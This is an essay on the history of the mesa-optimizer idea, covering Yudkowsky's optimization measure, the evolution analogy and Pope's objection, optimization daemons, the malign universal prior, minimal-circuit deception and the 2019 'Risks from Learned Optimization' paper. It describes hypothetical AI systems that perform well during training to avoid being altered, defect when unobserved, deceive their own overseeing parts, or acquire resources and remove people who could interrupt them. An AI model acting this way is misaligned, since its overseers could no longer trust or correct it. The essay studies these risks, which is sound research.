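The two-level structure of the mesa-optimizer concept is easier to see in Yudkowsky's writing from 2008. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* treats natural selection and human intelligence as examples of the same kind of process, one that hits very small targets in a large space of possibilities. It calls humans "optimized optimizers". In later terms, natural selection is the base optimizer and a human being is an optimizer that it found.

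Yudkowsky used this structure to argue about speed. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. An AI that could also redesign its own intelligence might therefore break with all past rates of progress. Yudkowsky did not discuss in the essay whether such an AI would have the goal its makers selected for. He called the reasoning analogical and good at best for qualitative predictions.

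*Measuring Optimization Power*, from October 2008, proposes a unit for this kind of success. Count all the possible outcomes, then count those at least as good as the one achieved, according to the optimizer's own preferences:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{all possible outcomes}}{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

Each bit of optimization halves the space of possibilities. A maze with ten two-way junctions has 1,024 possible routes. An agent that takes the single best route has exerted 10 bits of optimization, and an agent that takes one of the best four has exerted 8. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms had to find the one good setting among $2^{20}$, which required 20 bits.

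The measure has limits, some of which Yudkowsky pointed out. Someone has to know or infer what the optimizer prefers, since any string of 30 coin flips is improbable and could be what some mind wanted. A coin that always lands heads can be explained without a preference. For most real problems, nobody can calculate the measure exactly. One reader objected that the formula ignores the number of attempts, so a lucky first guess and an exhaustive search score the same. Because the measure depends only on outcomes and preferences, it cannot show whether a system searches internally, as the 2019 definition requires.

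In "Measuring Optimization Power," while discussing how impressive a solution looks to people, Yudkowsky noted that programmers built the chess computer Deep Blue once, whereas the machine had to optimize again in every game. Hubinger and colleagues later similarly distinguished the optimization used to train a system from the optimization the system does when it runs. They measured both in bits and cited Yudkowsky's essay for the unit, so the influence is documented in this case. The essay does not discuss goals that diverge.

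### From evolved minds to trained machines

Arguments about machine training came later, in writing about optimization daemons and then in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019). Even the 2019 paper leaves open whether future systems will contain dangerous mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as their example from "a different domain". They wrote that plants follow heuristics that evolution has selected in advance, while humans also search for ways to reach their goals and so can do entirely new things, such as building computers. Human goals differ from what evolution selects for, so some of these new behaviors, perhaps including a decision not to have children, do badly by evolution's standard.

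In a footnote, "Risks from Learned Optimization" presents the comparison with human evolution as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and cautions that it is not expected "to live up to intense scrutiny". As an existence proof, the comparison shows that an optimizer can produce another optimizer with a different goal, but it gives no estimate of how often gradient descent would do so.

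"Risks from Learned Optimization" bases its case that training might produce misaligned optimizers on separate arguments about machine learning, although it uses evolution to illustrate several of them. One argument is that proxies save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who feels pain can learn to avoid the injury without that calculation.

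Hubinger and colleagues also noted an important difference: gradient descent sets a network's weights directly, while evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain indirectly. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has on the order of $10^{14}$ connections, so even if every base pair described the brain, there would be only one bit for roughly every 17,000 connections. They called this an "information funnel". It favours compact solutions, such as a general ability to search instead of a long list of reflexes. It also favours simple goals, because a feeling of pain takes far less genetic information to specify than a model of inclusive fitness. For both reasons, evolution may have been more likely than current training methods to produce misaligned optimizers.

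Another difference is access to the relevant concepts. As Hubinger and colleagues noted, nothing that early humans saw or heard would have let them infer that DNA existed. A language model learns from text that discusses rewards, loss functions and what developers want. People who learn about evolution still use contraception, so understanding a criterion does not amount to caring about it. However, people learned about fitness long after their desires had evolved. Developers usually train a language model on text before rewarding it for particular behaviour, so the model already has the concept when its goals are taking shape.

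### Pope's objection

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is the most detailed attack on the analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect this often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards.

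Pope attributed that growth to the removal of an unusual bottleneck. If a brain makes two small learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution changes the genome once. In most animals, that learning is lost when the animal dies, a point Yudkowsky had made about cats in 2008. Human culture passes some of it on. Pope calculated that even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

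AI developers do not train systems this way. Pope argued that, to recreate the human case, they would have to build an inner optimizer whose loss function leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compared this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. If its cars explode, other manufacturers learn almost nothing about the safety of their own cars.

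Some of the meta-learning systems of 2016 resemble evolution more closely. An RL² network starts each new task with an empty memory, while an outer process slowly adjusts its weights. But the imbalance between inner and outer learning is far smaller than a billion to one. Pope cited a meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, and later work that did about as well with almost all of that loop removed.

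This is a strong objection to using evolution to predict a sudden jump in abilities. It matters less for the question of goals, because a system can have the wrong goal without outpacing the process that trained it, as with the agent that prefers red objects to doors.

Pope objected separately to the argument about goals. He argued that each person learns afresh from birth, so an ancient human and a modern one are two training runs with different data, not a single system that evolution trained in one environment and deployed in another. In his view, the differences in their behaviour are therefore no evidence that a single trained system will change its behaviour in a new setting. He thought the way people acquire values during their lives was a much better guide to AI training.

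Whether the modern environment is a new training run, as Pope argues, depends on what counts as the trained system. If it is the adult brain with everything it has learned, Pope is right. If it is the inherited reward machinery, selection shaped it in one environment and it now operates in another. Ackley and Littman's simulated agents had such a part, an evaluation network whose inherited weights stayed fixed for life. Taste buds are a real example. But on this second reading, the closest counterpart in AI is a reward function that developers wrote for one setting and used in another. Developers can read and change such a function directly, so evolution is weaker evidence about goals that form unseen inside a network.

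### The dispute since 2023

Defenders of the analogy first objected that Pope claimed too much. He had written that once we understand what caused the outcome in humans, and know that AI development lacks that cause, there is no reason to refer to evolution at all when forecasting AI. One critic answered that this standard would rule out most or almost all arguments from comparable cases, since some difference in mechanism can nearly always be found. The reply is fair, but it defends comparisons in general and does not show that human evolution is closely comparable to AI development.

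After Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, another critic called part of its evolutionary history misleading, singling out the claim that what animals learn dies with them. Young songbirds learn songs from older birds, and chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching others. If culture is older than humanity, its existence alone cannot explain the jump in human abilities, and something must have made human culture accumulate faster. This objection complicates Pope's account of abilities but does not affect his point about goals.

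In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still used human evolution to argue that developers will not get the goals they train for. They pointed out that the human taste for sugar now leads people to sweeteners without calories. Sweeteners support the argument better than low birth rates do, because culture explains little of their appeal. A receptor that evolved to detect sugar responds to a molecule that no ancestor encountered. The example still concerns inherited reward machinery, so it does not settle whether gradient descent produces similar mismatches inside a network. In December 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong also drew on the 2007 essays, citing "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" in a proposal to base the learning of human values on evolutionary psychology.

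Philosophers have also debated a different evolutionary argument, which is easy to confuse with this one. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection as companies copy the successful ones and drop the rest, and that this will make them selfish and power-seeking. He expected AI systems to end up with traits that help them survive and spread, whereas the alignment writers used evolution to show that a selected system may not have the selection criterion as its goal.

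Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, replied that selection by people who can foresee results is closer to domestication than to natural selection, and that breeders can select for docility. Yudkowsky had similarly written in 2001 that a chess AI would not evolve an instinct for self-preservation merely because its makers had used evolution. Boudry and Friederich accepted Hendrycks's conclusion for one case, in which superintelligent AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

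## Optimization daemons: searches that produce agents, 2014 to 2018

Human evolution is an example of one optimizer producing another. Between 2014 and 2018, alignment writers asked whether a computer's search for something other than an agent, such as a good prediction or a rocket design, might also produce an agent. They argued from theory and gave no example of a working system in which this had happened. One argument from 2016 includes an early version of deceptive alignment, in which agents behave well because bad behaviour would get them eliminated.

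### Tools that plan their own search

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "tool AI" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its advocates hoped to avoid dangerous agents by building software that only computes answers, as a route planner does. Bostrom replied that software has to search to solve problems that its programmers cannot. The programmers specify what counts as a solution, and the software looks through possibilities until it finds one that qualifies.

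Such a search may meet the criterion in a way nobody intended. Bostrom described an evolutionary search for a circuit that oscillates. The winning design used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up an oscillating signal from nearby computers. A search can also become dangerous while it is still running. Advanced software might plan its own work, deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. A plan that begins by acquiring more computers and removing people who might interrupt could score very well. Bostrom concluded that it might be safer to build an agent deliberately than to let agent-like behaviour emerge by accident from a powerful search.

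When software plans its search like this, the agent is the search process, or what was later called the base optimizer. Bostrom paid much less attention to agents that the search finds.

### The Arbital article

Yudkowsky named that case in *Optimization daemons*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The entry's date is uncertain, but the LessWrong Wiki page of the same name gives "probably in 2016". This fits with the researcher Jessica Taylor's use of the word "daemons" in the title of a post on 11 February 2017.

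Yudkowsky proposed the word "daemon" for an optimizer that arises in this way, especially if it is more powerful than the system that produced it or has different goals. Humans are daemons of natural selection in this sense.

In the entry's AI example, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with very broad abilities, heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems. A daemon emerges and takes over the AGI. Its goal is to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available RAM, the computer's working memory. Yudkowsky did not explain how this would happen. One possible mechanism is that the AGI keeps whichever versions of an internal process perform best. If versions with more memory perform better, the AGI will tend to keep versions that seek memory, or some signal that usually accompanies it.

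Yudkowsky also warned against expecting an AGI's daemons to be humane just because natural selection had produced creatures more humane than itself.

He wanted at least one of four conditions to hold wherever a system is under optimization pressure:

- The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and developers can know this reliably. Yudkowsky thought that existing systems probably met this condition, except perhaps for the knowing.
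- The thing being optimized is too limited to contain a daemon, however hard the search. His example was a three-layer network with no recurrent connections and fewer than a trillion neurons.
- The AI understands the problem of daemons well enough to avoid creating reasoning mechanisms outside itself. A rule against one type of daemon might not be enough, because a very similar type could escape it.
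- The AI creates only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. If it has a shutdown button, for example, the same button must stop every subagent.

Only the conditions about weak pressure and limited systems apply to ordinary training, because gradient descent understands nothing and has no goals to share. The other two are about an already intelligent and safe AI that might be overthrown by one of its own parts. The recurrent networks researchers trained in 2016, such as RL², were not in the limited class in Yudkowsky's example, so the main reassurance was that the pressure on them was probably still too weak to produce daemons.

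### Reasoners inside the universal prior

Paul Christiano reached a similar worry from the theory of prediction in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016). The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is an idealized method for predicting any sequence of bits. It gives every possible program $p$ a weight of 2 to the minus its length $\ell(p)$ in bits. The probability of a sequence $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

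$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Suppose only three programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and predicts that the next bit is 1, and the other two are 12 bits long and predict 0. The shorter program has four times the weight of each of the others, so the probability of a 1 is 4/6, or about 67 per cent. No computer can calculate the full sum, and the weights don't depend on how long a program runs.

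A short program can produce its output indirectly. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) imagined a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program is then to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and run it with a single command. This would also bypass any security features of the new language.

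Christiano's argument goes through these steps:

1. In 2020, someone records bits from a camera, uses the universal prior to predict the next ones, and bases important decisions on the result.
2. The program they want to rely on simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records. It is not especially short, because it has to pick out one sensor from a vast number of places and times.
3. Other short programs simulate different universes with simple laws, and run for an enormously long time. Intelligent life evolves in some of them and gains control of much of its universe.
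4. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, and realize that their behaviour may therefore affect someone's universal prior. They look for places in their universe from which a simple program would be likely to read its output.
5. They simulate other civilizations to find out who uses the prior for important decisions, and then write the bits that those users will observe. Their program predicts the camera correctly, so it keeps its weight.
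6. When a decision matters to them, they write different bits to steer it their way.

Christiano called the change of behaviour at the end a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for when an AI that cooperated while it was weak turns against its makers.

The fewer bits it takes to specify these reasoners, the more weight they have. Xu made a rough estimate of the number using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He allowed 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading the output, for a total of 16. He gave 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody knows which starting patterns would produce intelligence.

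Christiano thought that the reasoners also had a powerful advantage in choosing their targets. A program that reads the camera needs bits to single out that camera from all the places in the universe, most of which matter to nobody. The reasoners can ignore any sequence that does not feed into an important decision. If only one sequence in a quadrillion does, they save about 50 bits, and each bit saved doubles a program's weight. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that they will act on the plan, that offsets less than 7 of those bits.

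These reasoners have much the same motive as a deceptively aligned system, because they predict well in order to stay influential. However, the universal prior only drops programs that the data contradict and never modifies a program, so the reasoners don't need to protect their objectives from being altered. "Risks from Learned Optimization" added that motive for behaving well in 2019.

The 2019 authors had access to this argument. Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization" with four others, published a clarification of it on 11 July 2018, according to LessWrong's dated list of posts, *Malign Prior Arguments*.

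### Can the reasoners control their output?

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to cheat must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu answered that the cheating takes no extra instructions, because the program only has to simulate a universe whose inhabitants work out the strategy themselves.

Michael Cohen raised a harder objection in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). In the standard formal model, a machine calculates on work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape that it cannot read. The inhabitants live on the work tapes, so they cannot learn by observation which events in their world produce a 0 or a 1. Cohen gave the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which writes 0, writes 1 or does nothing. The inhabitants would face $3^{80}$ equally likely possibilities,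 or about $10^{38}$, and no amount of intelligence would help them choose. Cohen also thought that if they believed their world ran only as long as its output was accurate, most would not want to risk a change.

Christiano replied that the same difficulty applies to the program that reads the camera. None of Cohen's $3^{80}$ rules would read out a camera either, because doing so takes many more instructions. If our physics were the Game of Life, a recording on a hard drive would be an arbitrary pattern of cells moving across the grid, which would be very hard to pick out. The inhabitants of another universe could make much more conspicuous signals, such as patterns of star-sized clumps of matter or events of unprecedented energy, and could use many channels at once. Their signals need only be easier to read than a camera whose builders never thought about making it easy to read out.

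This is a good answer to the claim that ignorance makes control impossible, because the relevant comparison is between two programs that both need an output rule. It does not show that the reasoners would think the effort worthwhile. Xu acknowledged that simulating other civilizations accurately enough might take more computing power than the reasoners would want to use. Their influence would also be limited, since a program is ruled out as soon as it outputs a wrong bit. They might get only one chance to deceive, although one would be enough for a very important decision.

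Nobody can run the universal prior, so the argument's practical importance depends on whether it applies to other methods. In a review beneath Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that it does. She thought that any powerful AI was at risk if it favoured simple explanations and tried to explain why it had its particular observations. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, similarly argued that a more general argument could replace the part about Solomonoff's prior.

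Others remained doubtful. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the argument requires the reasoners to understand a predictor well enough to control it, using less computing power than the predictor takes to run. One commenter replied that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth took the argument more seriously than he had before but still had many reservations.

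### Would an ideal agent have daemons?

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in 2017 whether daemons were a problem only for badly designed agents. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, which Taylor called mostly a restatement of Christiano's points, describes an agent A that wants to design a rocket that will reach Neptune. A can think about rockets directly or simulate an alien civilization B and ask it for a design. B has a reason to supply a design that works, because A will not use it otherwise. But B may include robots in the design that pursue B's own values.

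Taylor found it odd that A could do better by thinking about someone else who thinks about rockets. To make the situation precise, Taylor used a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string of bits. A design works only if its hash starts with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the first bit of the design itself has a certain value. Finding a working design by trial and error would take about $2^{100}$ attempts, or roughly $10^{30}$, but checking one takes a single step. B knows two working designs, one treacherous and one harmless, while A knows neither. B sends the treacherous one. A confirms that it works and accepts it, because A cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery.

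If A could see everything B knew, it would take the harmless design. In principle A should be able to see this, because it is running the simulation of B. Taylor therefore suggested that an ideal agent might learn every fact that its own computations reveal, leaving its subagents with no private knowledge to exploit. Existing algorithms did not do this. For example, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a kind of market, and it learns some facts only when its internal traders act on them. One reader thought that an agent probably could not extract all this knowledge and still run efficiently.

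Twelve days later, in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, Taylor partly changed position, arguing that even a maximally efficient agent would probably have daemons and spend some of its resources defending itself against them. Taylor pictured an agent as a tree, with a main goal at the top, subagents with subgoals below it, and further subagents below those. A goal could become corrupted at each level.

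Taylor compared this with cancer in whales. A cancer that takes over a whale cannot gather food, and it would need protection from cancers of its own. Any animal that lives as whales do needs such defences, so cancer does not put whales at a particular disadvantage. Likewise, an AI with the goals its designers want would have no greater need for defences than an equally capable AI with other goals.

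Extra safety would still require substantial resources, however. Taylor worried that if each level of a hierarchy used 10 per cent more resources to control the level below, the total would rise by far more than 10 per cent. If the increases simply multiplied, seven levels would nearly double the total.

A defence could also miss the real threats. An agent that cared only about an idealized computer would guard against attacks possible on that computer and ignore physical flaws in real ones, such as memory chips in which repeatedly accessing one row can change bits in the next. A later commenter doubted that a well-built mind would have sophisticated daemons, since the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover. Taylor's argument for them was an informal sketch, and an efficient system can divide its work among parts without giving each one enough intelligence to rebel.

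### Are the smallest circuits safe?

*Open question* (Christiano, 2018) linked to the Arbital entry but described a case much closer to ordinary machine learning, in which someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and uses it to predict the future. The algorithm may be a daemon that predicts well because it has realized that only good predictors survive. Under other conditions, it might use its predictions to pursue its own goals.

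Christiano attributed the problem with the universal prior to "too much compute". The prior does not penalize running time, so a short program can simulate whole civilizations. He therefore considered the opposite extreme and asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates, and each step of reasoning takes additional gates.

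Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem could not contain a daemon. Such a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and during training the answer is always yes. Replacing that reasoning with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that solves the problem equally well and could never choose to predict badly. This intuition was hard to prove because nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and its reasoning might be so entangled with the useful work, or so well encrypted, that no efficient method could remove it.

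Wei Dai, who had applied the example of human evolution to AI in 2003, argued the opposite in a comment. Proxy goals such as eating tasty food save computation, so the smallest circuit that did as well as humans at spreading its genes would presumably have such goals too. It would keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped.

Christiano agreed, and distinguished two kinds of daemon:

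- An *upstream* daemon pursues something that leads to good performance on the training data, as a taste for sugar once led to more descendants.
- A *downstream* daemon pursues something that good performance leads to, such as its own survival, and performs well in order to get it.

The maze agent that likes red things is an upstream daemon. It would be a downstream daemon if it understood training and walked to doors so that training wouldn't alter it. Only a downstream daemon reasons about whether to perform well, so an upstream daemon has no such reasoning for Christiano's shortcut to remove. He thought upstream daemons were much more likely but easier to deal with, because developers could test a system in a wider range of situations. A downstream daemon, by contrast, would look for the first chance to defect unnoticed.

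Dai observed that the Arbital entry describes only upstream daemons. Christiano replied that people usually imagine daemons starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. A year before "Risks from Learned Optimization", Christiano had publicly distinguished between a system with a mistaken goal and one that performs well as a strategy.

Other readers suggested tasks that have an agent built into them. For example, the smallest circuit that predicts a hostile opponent's moves may have to contain a model of that opponent. Christiano wanted to exclude such cases because the agent comes from the task, not the search.

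Evan Hubinger gave a more general answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, posted on 7 September 2019. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, the fastest program for some tasks may have to learn a good policy while it runs, and that policy is likely to be deceptive. Xu explained why a program chosen for speed could still contain wasteful reasoning. If the program has to search for a neural network before using it, finding the fastest network would take longer, so the program may finish sooner if it uses a slower one. The slower network could use the spare computation for deception.

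Rohin Shah doubted this in the newsletter. A fast program might store the best policy for each task and choose among them. This works well if there are few tasks, but every stored policy takes up gates. If 40 yes-or-no features determined which policy was best, there could be about a trillion policies to store, and a circuit that learned the right one when needed might be much smaller. Hubinger's argument is more persuasive for varied tasks, but it still assumes that the inner search would produce deceptive policies.

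Christiano later called the argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. He then asked whether a search for small circuits could itself cause deception, or whether some less careful search inside the circuit was always responsible. If the inner search was always responsible, he hoped training could encourage a system to take the same precautions in its own searches that its developers had taken in theirs.

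### From parts of an agent to the whole system

*Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, grouped several of these worries under the name "subsystem alignment". Such an agent is made of parts that can work against each other. For example, one part may try to form accurate beliefs while another tries to get results and judges its success by those beliefs. If the second part becomes much more capable, deceiving the first may be easier than changing the world.

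Demski and Garrabrant connected the problem with search. People search a large space of possible solutions when they do not know how to solve a problem directly, and that space may contain agents with other goals. Giving up search is not an obvious remedy, because it is unclear how else to solve such problems.

By 2018, writers had applied the same basic worry to agents in very different positions:

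| Work | What does the searching | Where the unwanted agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2014 | Software looking for a solution | Mainly in the search process itself |
| Arbital, about 2016 | An AGI improving its internal systems | In a subsystem that may take over the AGI |
| Christiano 2016 | A method that weights programs by length and drops those that fail | In a universe that one program simulates |
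| Taylor 2017 | An agent that simulates others or delegates to subagents | In a simulation or subagent |
| Christiano 2018 | A search for an algorithm that predicts well | In the algorithm that the search selects, which may itself be the agent |

The possible defences differ accordingly. An AGI can inspect a subagent or limit its resources. People who use a universal prior could try to make their choice of prior unpredictable, which Xu suggested would make it harder for simulated reasoners to target them. When the trained system is itself the unwanted optimizer, there is no trustworthy AI to keep it in check, so its developers have to prevent or detect the problem themselves.

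The people involved were in close contact. Taylor credited conversations with "Scott" and "Paul", very probably Garrabrant and Christiano, for the ideas in the second daemon post. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, which starts from the premise that the universal prior is malign, also came out of conversations with them. Garrabrant and four others later wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", which uses the term "mesa-optimizer" only for the trained system itself.

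## What the 2019 paper defined, borrowed and renamed

*Risks from Learned Optimization* took one case from the daemon literature, a trained system that is itself an optimizer, and developed terms and arguments specific to it. It drew much of its material from earlier work, which it usually cited. Its new contributions were mostly distinctions, the most important being between a system that has learned what training rewards and one that has adopted it as its own objective.

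### A summer programme and a list of thanks

Hubinger came across the problem as a student. In a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, he said that a programming internship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) led him to its Summer Fellows Program, where participants try doing research together. People there were discussing what they then called "optimization daemons". Hubinger understood this as the worry that training a model on an objective may not produce a model that is trying to achieve that objective. He and some other participants began working on the problem, and their work led to the paper.

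This was in 2018. Hubinger created the repository for the paper's text on 12 February 2019, according to a public index of code projects. MIRI announced the paper in *New paper* (2019) on 7 June, a week after it appeared on the Alignment Forum. The evidence for the paper's debt to the daemon literature is therefore Hubinger's testimony as well as the paper's footnote.

On the LessWrong version, evhub noted that Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse contributed equally. That group does not include the fifth author, Scott Garrabrant. MIRI supported the research.

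"Risks from Learned Optimization" thanks thirteen people by name for comments on earlier versions, and another version adds Kate Woolverton. It also cites work by five of those thanked, Paul Christiano, Eric Drexler, Jan Leike, Stuart Armstrong and Buck Shlegeris. They had a chance to see how the paper used their ideas, although the thanks do not show that they agreed with it. Hubinger worked more closely with Christiano later, at OpenAI, and told the Future of Life Institute that this opportunity was a result of the paper.

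### Why "mesa" replaced "daemon"

Hubinger and colleagues called the daemon framework "potentially misleading". The word came from discussions of human nature and evolution, and they thought it made people imagine something too human. In Yudkowsky's Arbital entry, for example, a daemon takes over an AGI from inside. The 2019 paper instead treats the whole network as the mesa-optimizer. The base optimizer is normally a simple procedure such as gradient descent, which does not deliberately create a helper.

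"Inner optimizer" would have been a plainer name, but the unfamiliar "mesa-optimizer" brought fewer associations with it. Hubinger later explained in a comment that "inner optimizer" had regularly led readers to think of several optimizing subsystems within a network, and that "mesa-optimizer" caused this confusion much less often.

The paper's Greek etymology is doubtful. "Risks from Learned Optimization" says that *meta* is Greek for "above" and *mesa* for "below", citing Joe Cheal's article in a journal of neuro-linguistic programming, a school of coaching and therapy. One reader objected that a Greek speaker would hardly recognise the two as opposites. *Mesa* means "inside", and *meta* can mean "with", "after" or "beyond". The modern sense of *meta* as going up a level probably comes from "metaphysics", originally the subject that came after physics.

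Hubinger conceded that the justification was weak but thought the word worked as an English coinage. One of his co-authors regretted the mistake and remained dissatisfied with both "mesa" and "optimiser", even though the group had spent a lot of time on the terms. Hubinger still repeated the explanation on AXRP in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's popular account, *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), also presents "mesa" as a Greek prefix that means the opposite of "meta". The correct translation, "inside", would suit an optimizer produced by another optimizer, but it would also bring back the image of a creature inside the machine.

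### Dividing the reward-result gap

The 2019 paper's central distinction starts from the *reward-result gap*, a concept in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike and colleagues. In their work, a learned "reward model" supplies the rewards that train an agent. The gap is the difference between this reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the trained agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method that infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour.

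For the maze agent that prefers red objects to doors, the training reward is "reach a door" and the recovered function is "reach something red". This difference does not show what happened inside the agent.

Hubinger and colleagues renamed the recovered function the *behavioral objective* and placed the mesa-objective between it and the base objective. If the mesa-objective differs from the base objective, the agent's behaviour will eventually differ too. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the first of these gaps, which causes the second. (At one point the paper describes the reward-result gap more loosely, as any difference between what a system does and what its programmers want. That would include failures of outer alignment as well.)

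Every system has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap. The bottle cap's objective can be a function that gives 1 for doing exactly what a bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. This function fits the behavior perfectly but is useless for prediction, because it only restates that behavior. An optimizer's objective is more informative because the system will use it to choose actions in situations nobody has observed.

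This last step assumes that internal search is enough to make a system pursue a coherent goal. Hubinger and colleagues stated this assumption in a footnote and added that it was unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. If a network without search could pursue a harmful goal just as persistently, the definition of a mesa-optimizer would leave out some of the systems they were worried about.

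### When training might favour inner search

A system can do well because it learned good responses in training or because it works out good actions for itself. Hubinger and colleagues treated these as two ways of applying optimization power, which they measured in Yudkowsky's bits. Noughts and crosses needs no search, since a short set of rules is enough to play it perfectly. Chess, shogi and Go have far too many positions for such rules. The best programs for those games in 2019 combined learned judgement with a hand-written tree search.

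The paper offers a simple model of the choice. Suppose an environment has $N$ instances, such as $N$ different mazes, and each requires a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend. It uses $f(x)$ of them to produce a system that can do $x$ bits of search in any instance, and divides the rest equally among the instances as ready-made tuning. The total for each instance is

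$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the model assumes that training picks the $x$ that makes this as large as possible, without spending more than $P$. The paper does not specify $f$. With $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 10{,}000$ as an illustration, the totals are:

| Instances ($N$) | Total without search ($x = 0$) | Best $x$ | Total with the best $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
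| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

With 10 instances, search adds almost nothing, but with 1,000 it makes the total ten times as large. A bit of tuning helps in only one instance, while the ability to search is available in all of them, so the bits used to build it are divided among more instances as $N$ grows. Here the best $x$ is $N/2$, as long as training has enough bits to reach it. For 1,000 instances that would be 500, which would take 250,000 bits. Training has fewer than that, so it uses all of them on a system that can do 100 bits of search.

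This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that tuning for one instance is useless in the others. If it were equally useful in all of them, $N$ would in effect be 1, the best $x$ would be 0.5, and there would be hardly any search. Real environments fall somewhere in between, and the paper acknowledges that $N$ is vague, because a set of mazes may differ in layout but share every general principle.

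The model also assumes that the training needed to build a searcher does not depend on $N$. Hubinger and colleagues justified this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever it is applied. If searching well in more varied environments instead took proportionally more training, so that $f(x) = Nx^2$, the best $x$ would be 0.5 for any $N$, and variety would no longer favour search.

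The assumption that the training needed rises smoothly with the amount of search is questionable too, since half a search algorithm may be no use at all. If training had to use 2,000 bits before the system could search at all, then with 10 instances a system that did 5 bits of search would total 802.5, well below the 1,000 available without search. With 100 instances, search could still give a higher total, but only 105 compared with 100.

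The paper treats this last difficulty as one of *reachability*. Gradient descent can produce an optimizer only if a path of nearly continuous improvement leads to one. The outcome also depends heavily on which algorithms the network can represent. Hubinger and colleagues called this "model capacity" in one version and "algorithmic range" in the glossary on MIRI's page for *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*. A lookup table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer. A recurrent network is a better candidate because it can store intermediate results and keep computing.

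#### Short programs and models of people

A second argument applies even when there is only one instance. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. For a single maze with 10,000 two-way turns, listing the correct turns takes 10,000 bits, but a program that finds a path through any maze it is shown might be much shorter. Training on one maze with strong pressure for short programs could therefore produce a general maze-solver.

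The network does need to be shown the maze when it runs, and searching takes time, so a penalty on running time would favour the stored list. The argument therefore depends on which kind of simplicity training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues said this was less clear for realistic training methods than for a hypothetical search for the shortest program.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also suggested that tasks involving people might encourage search. Humans often plan, so a network that predicts them well may contain something like a planning process, which it could then use to choose its own actions. This could happen even if no one asks for a model of humans, because people wrote or made much of the data that networks learn from. The suggestion came from a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Garrabrant. However, a network can predict a planner without planning its own actions, and it would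 count as a mesa-optimizer only if it did both.

If variety encourages inner search, developers could discourage it by training many narrow systems instead of one general system. The paper credits this idea to Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services*, a 2019 account of how advanced AI might develop as a collection of specialised services. Developers could also write the search by hand and use training only to learn the objective, which reduces the benefit of developing a second search inside the network.

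### Training judges results, not goals

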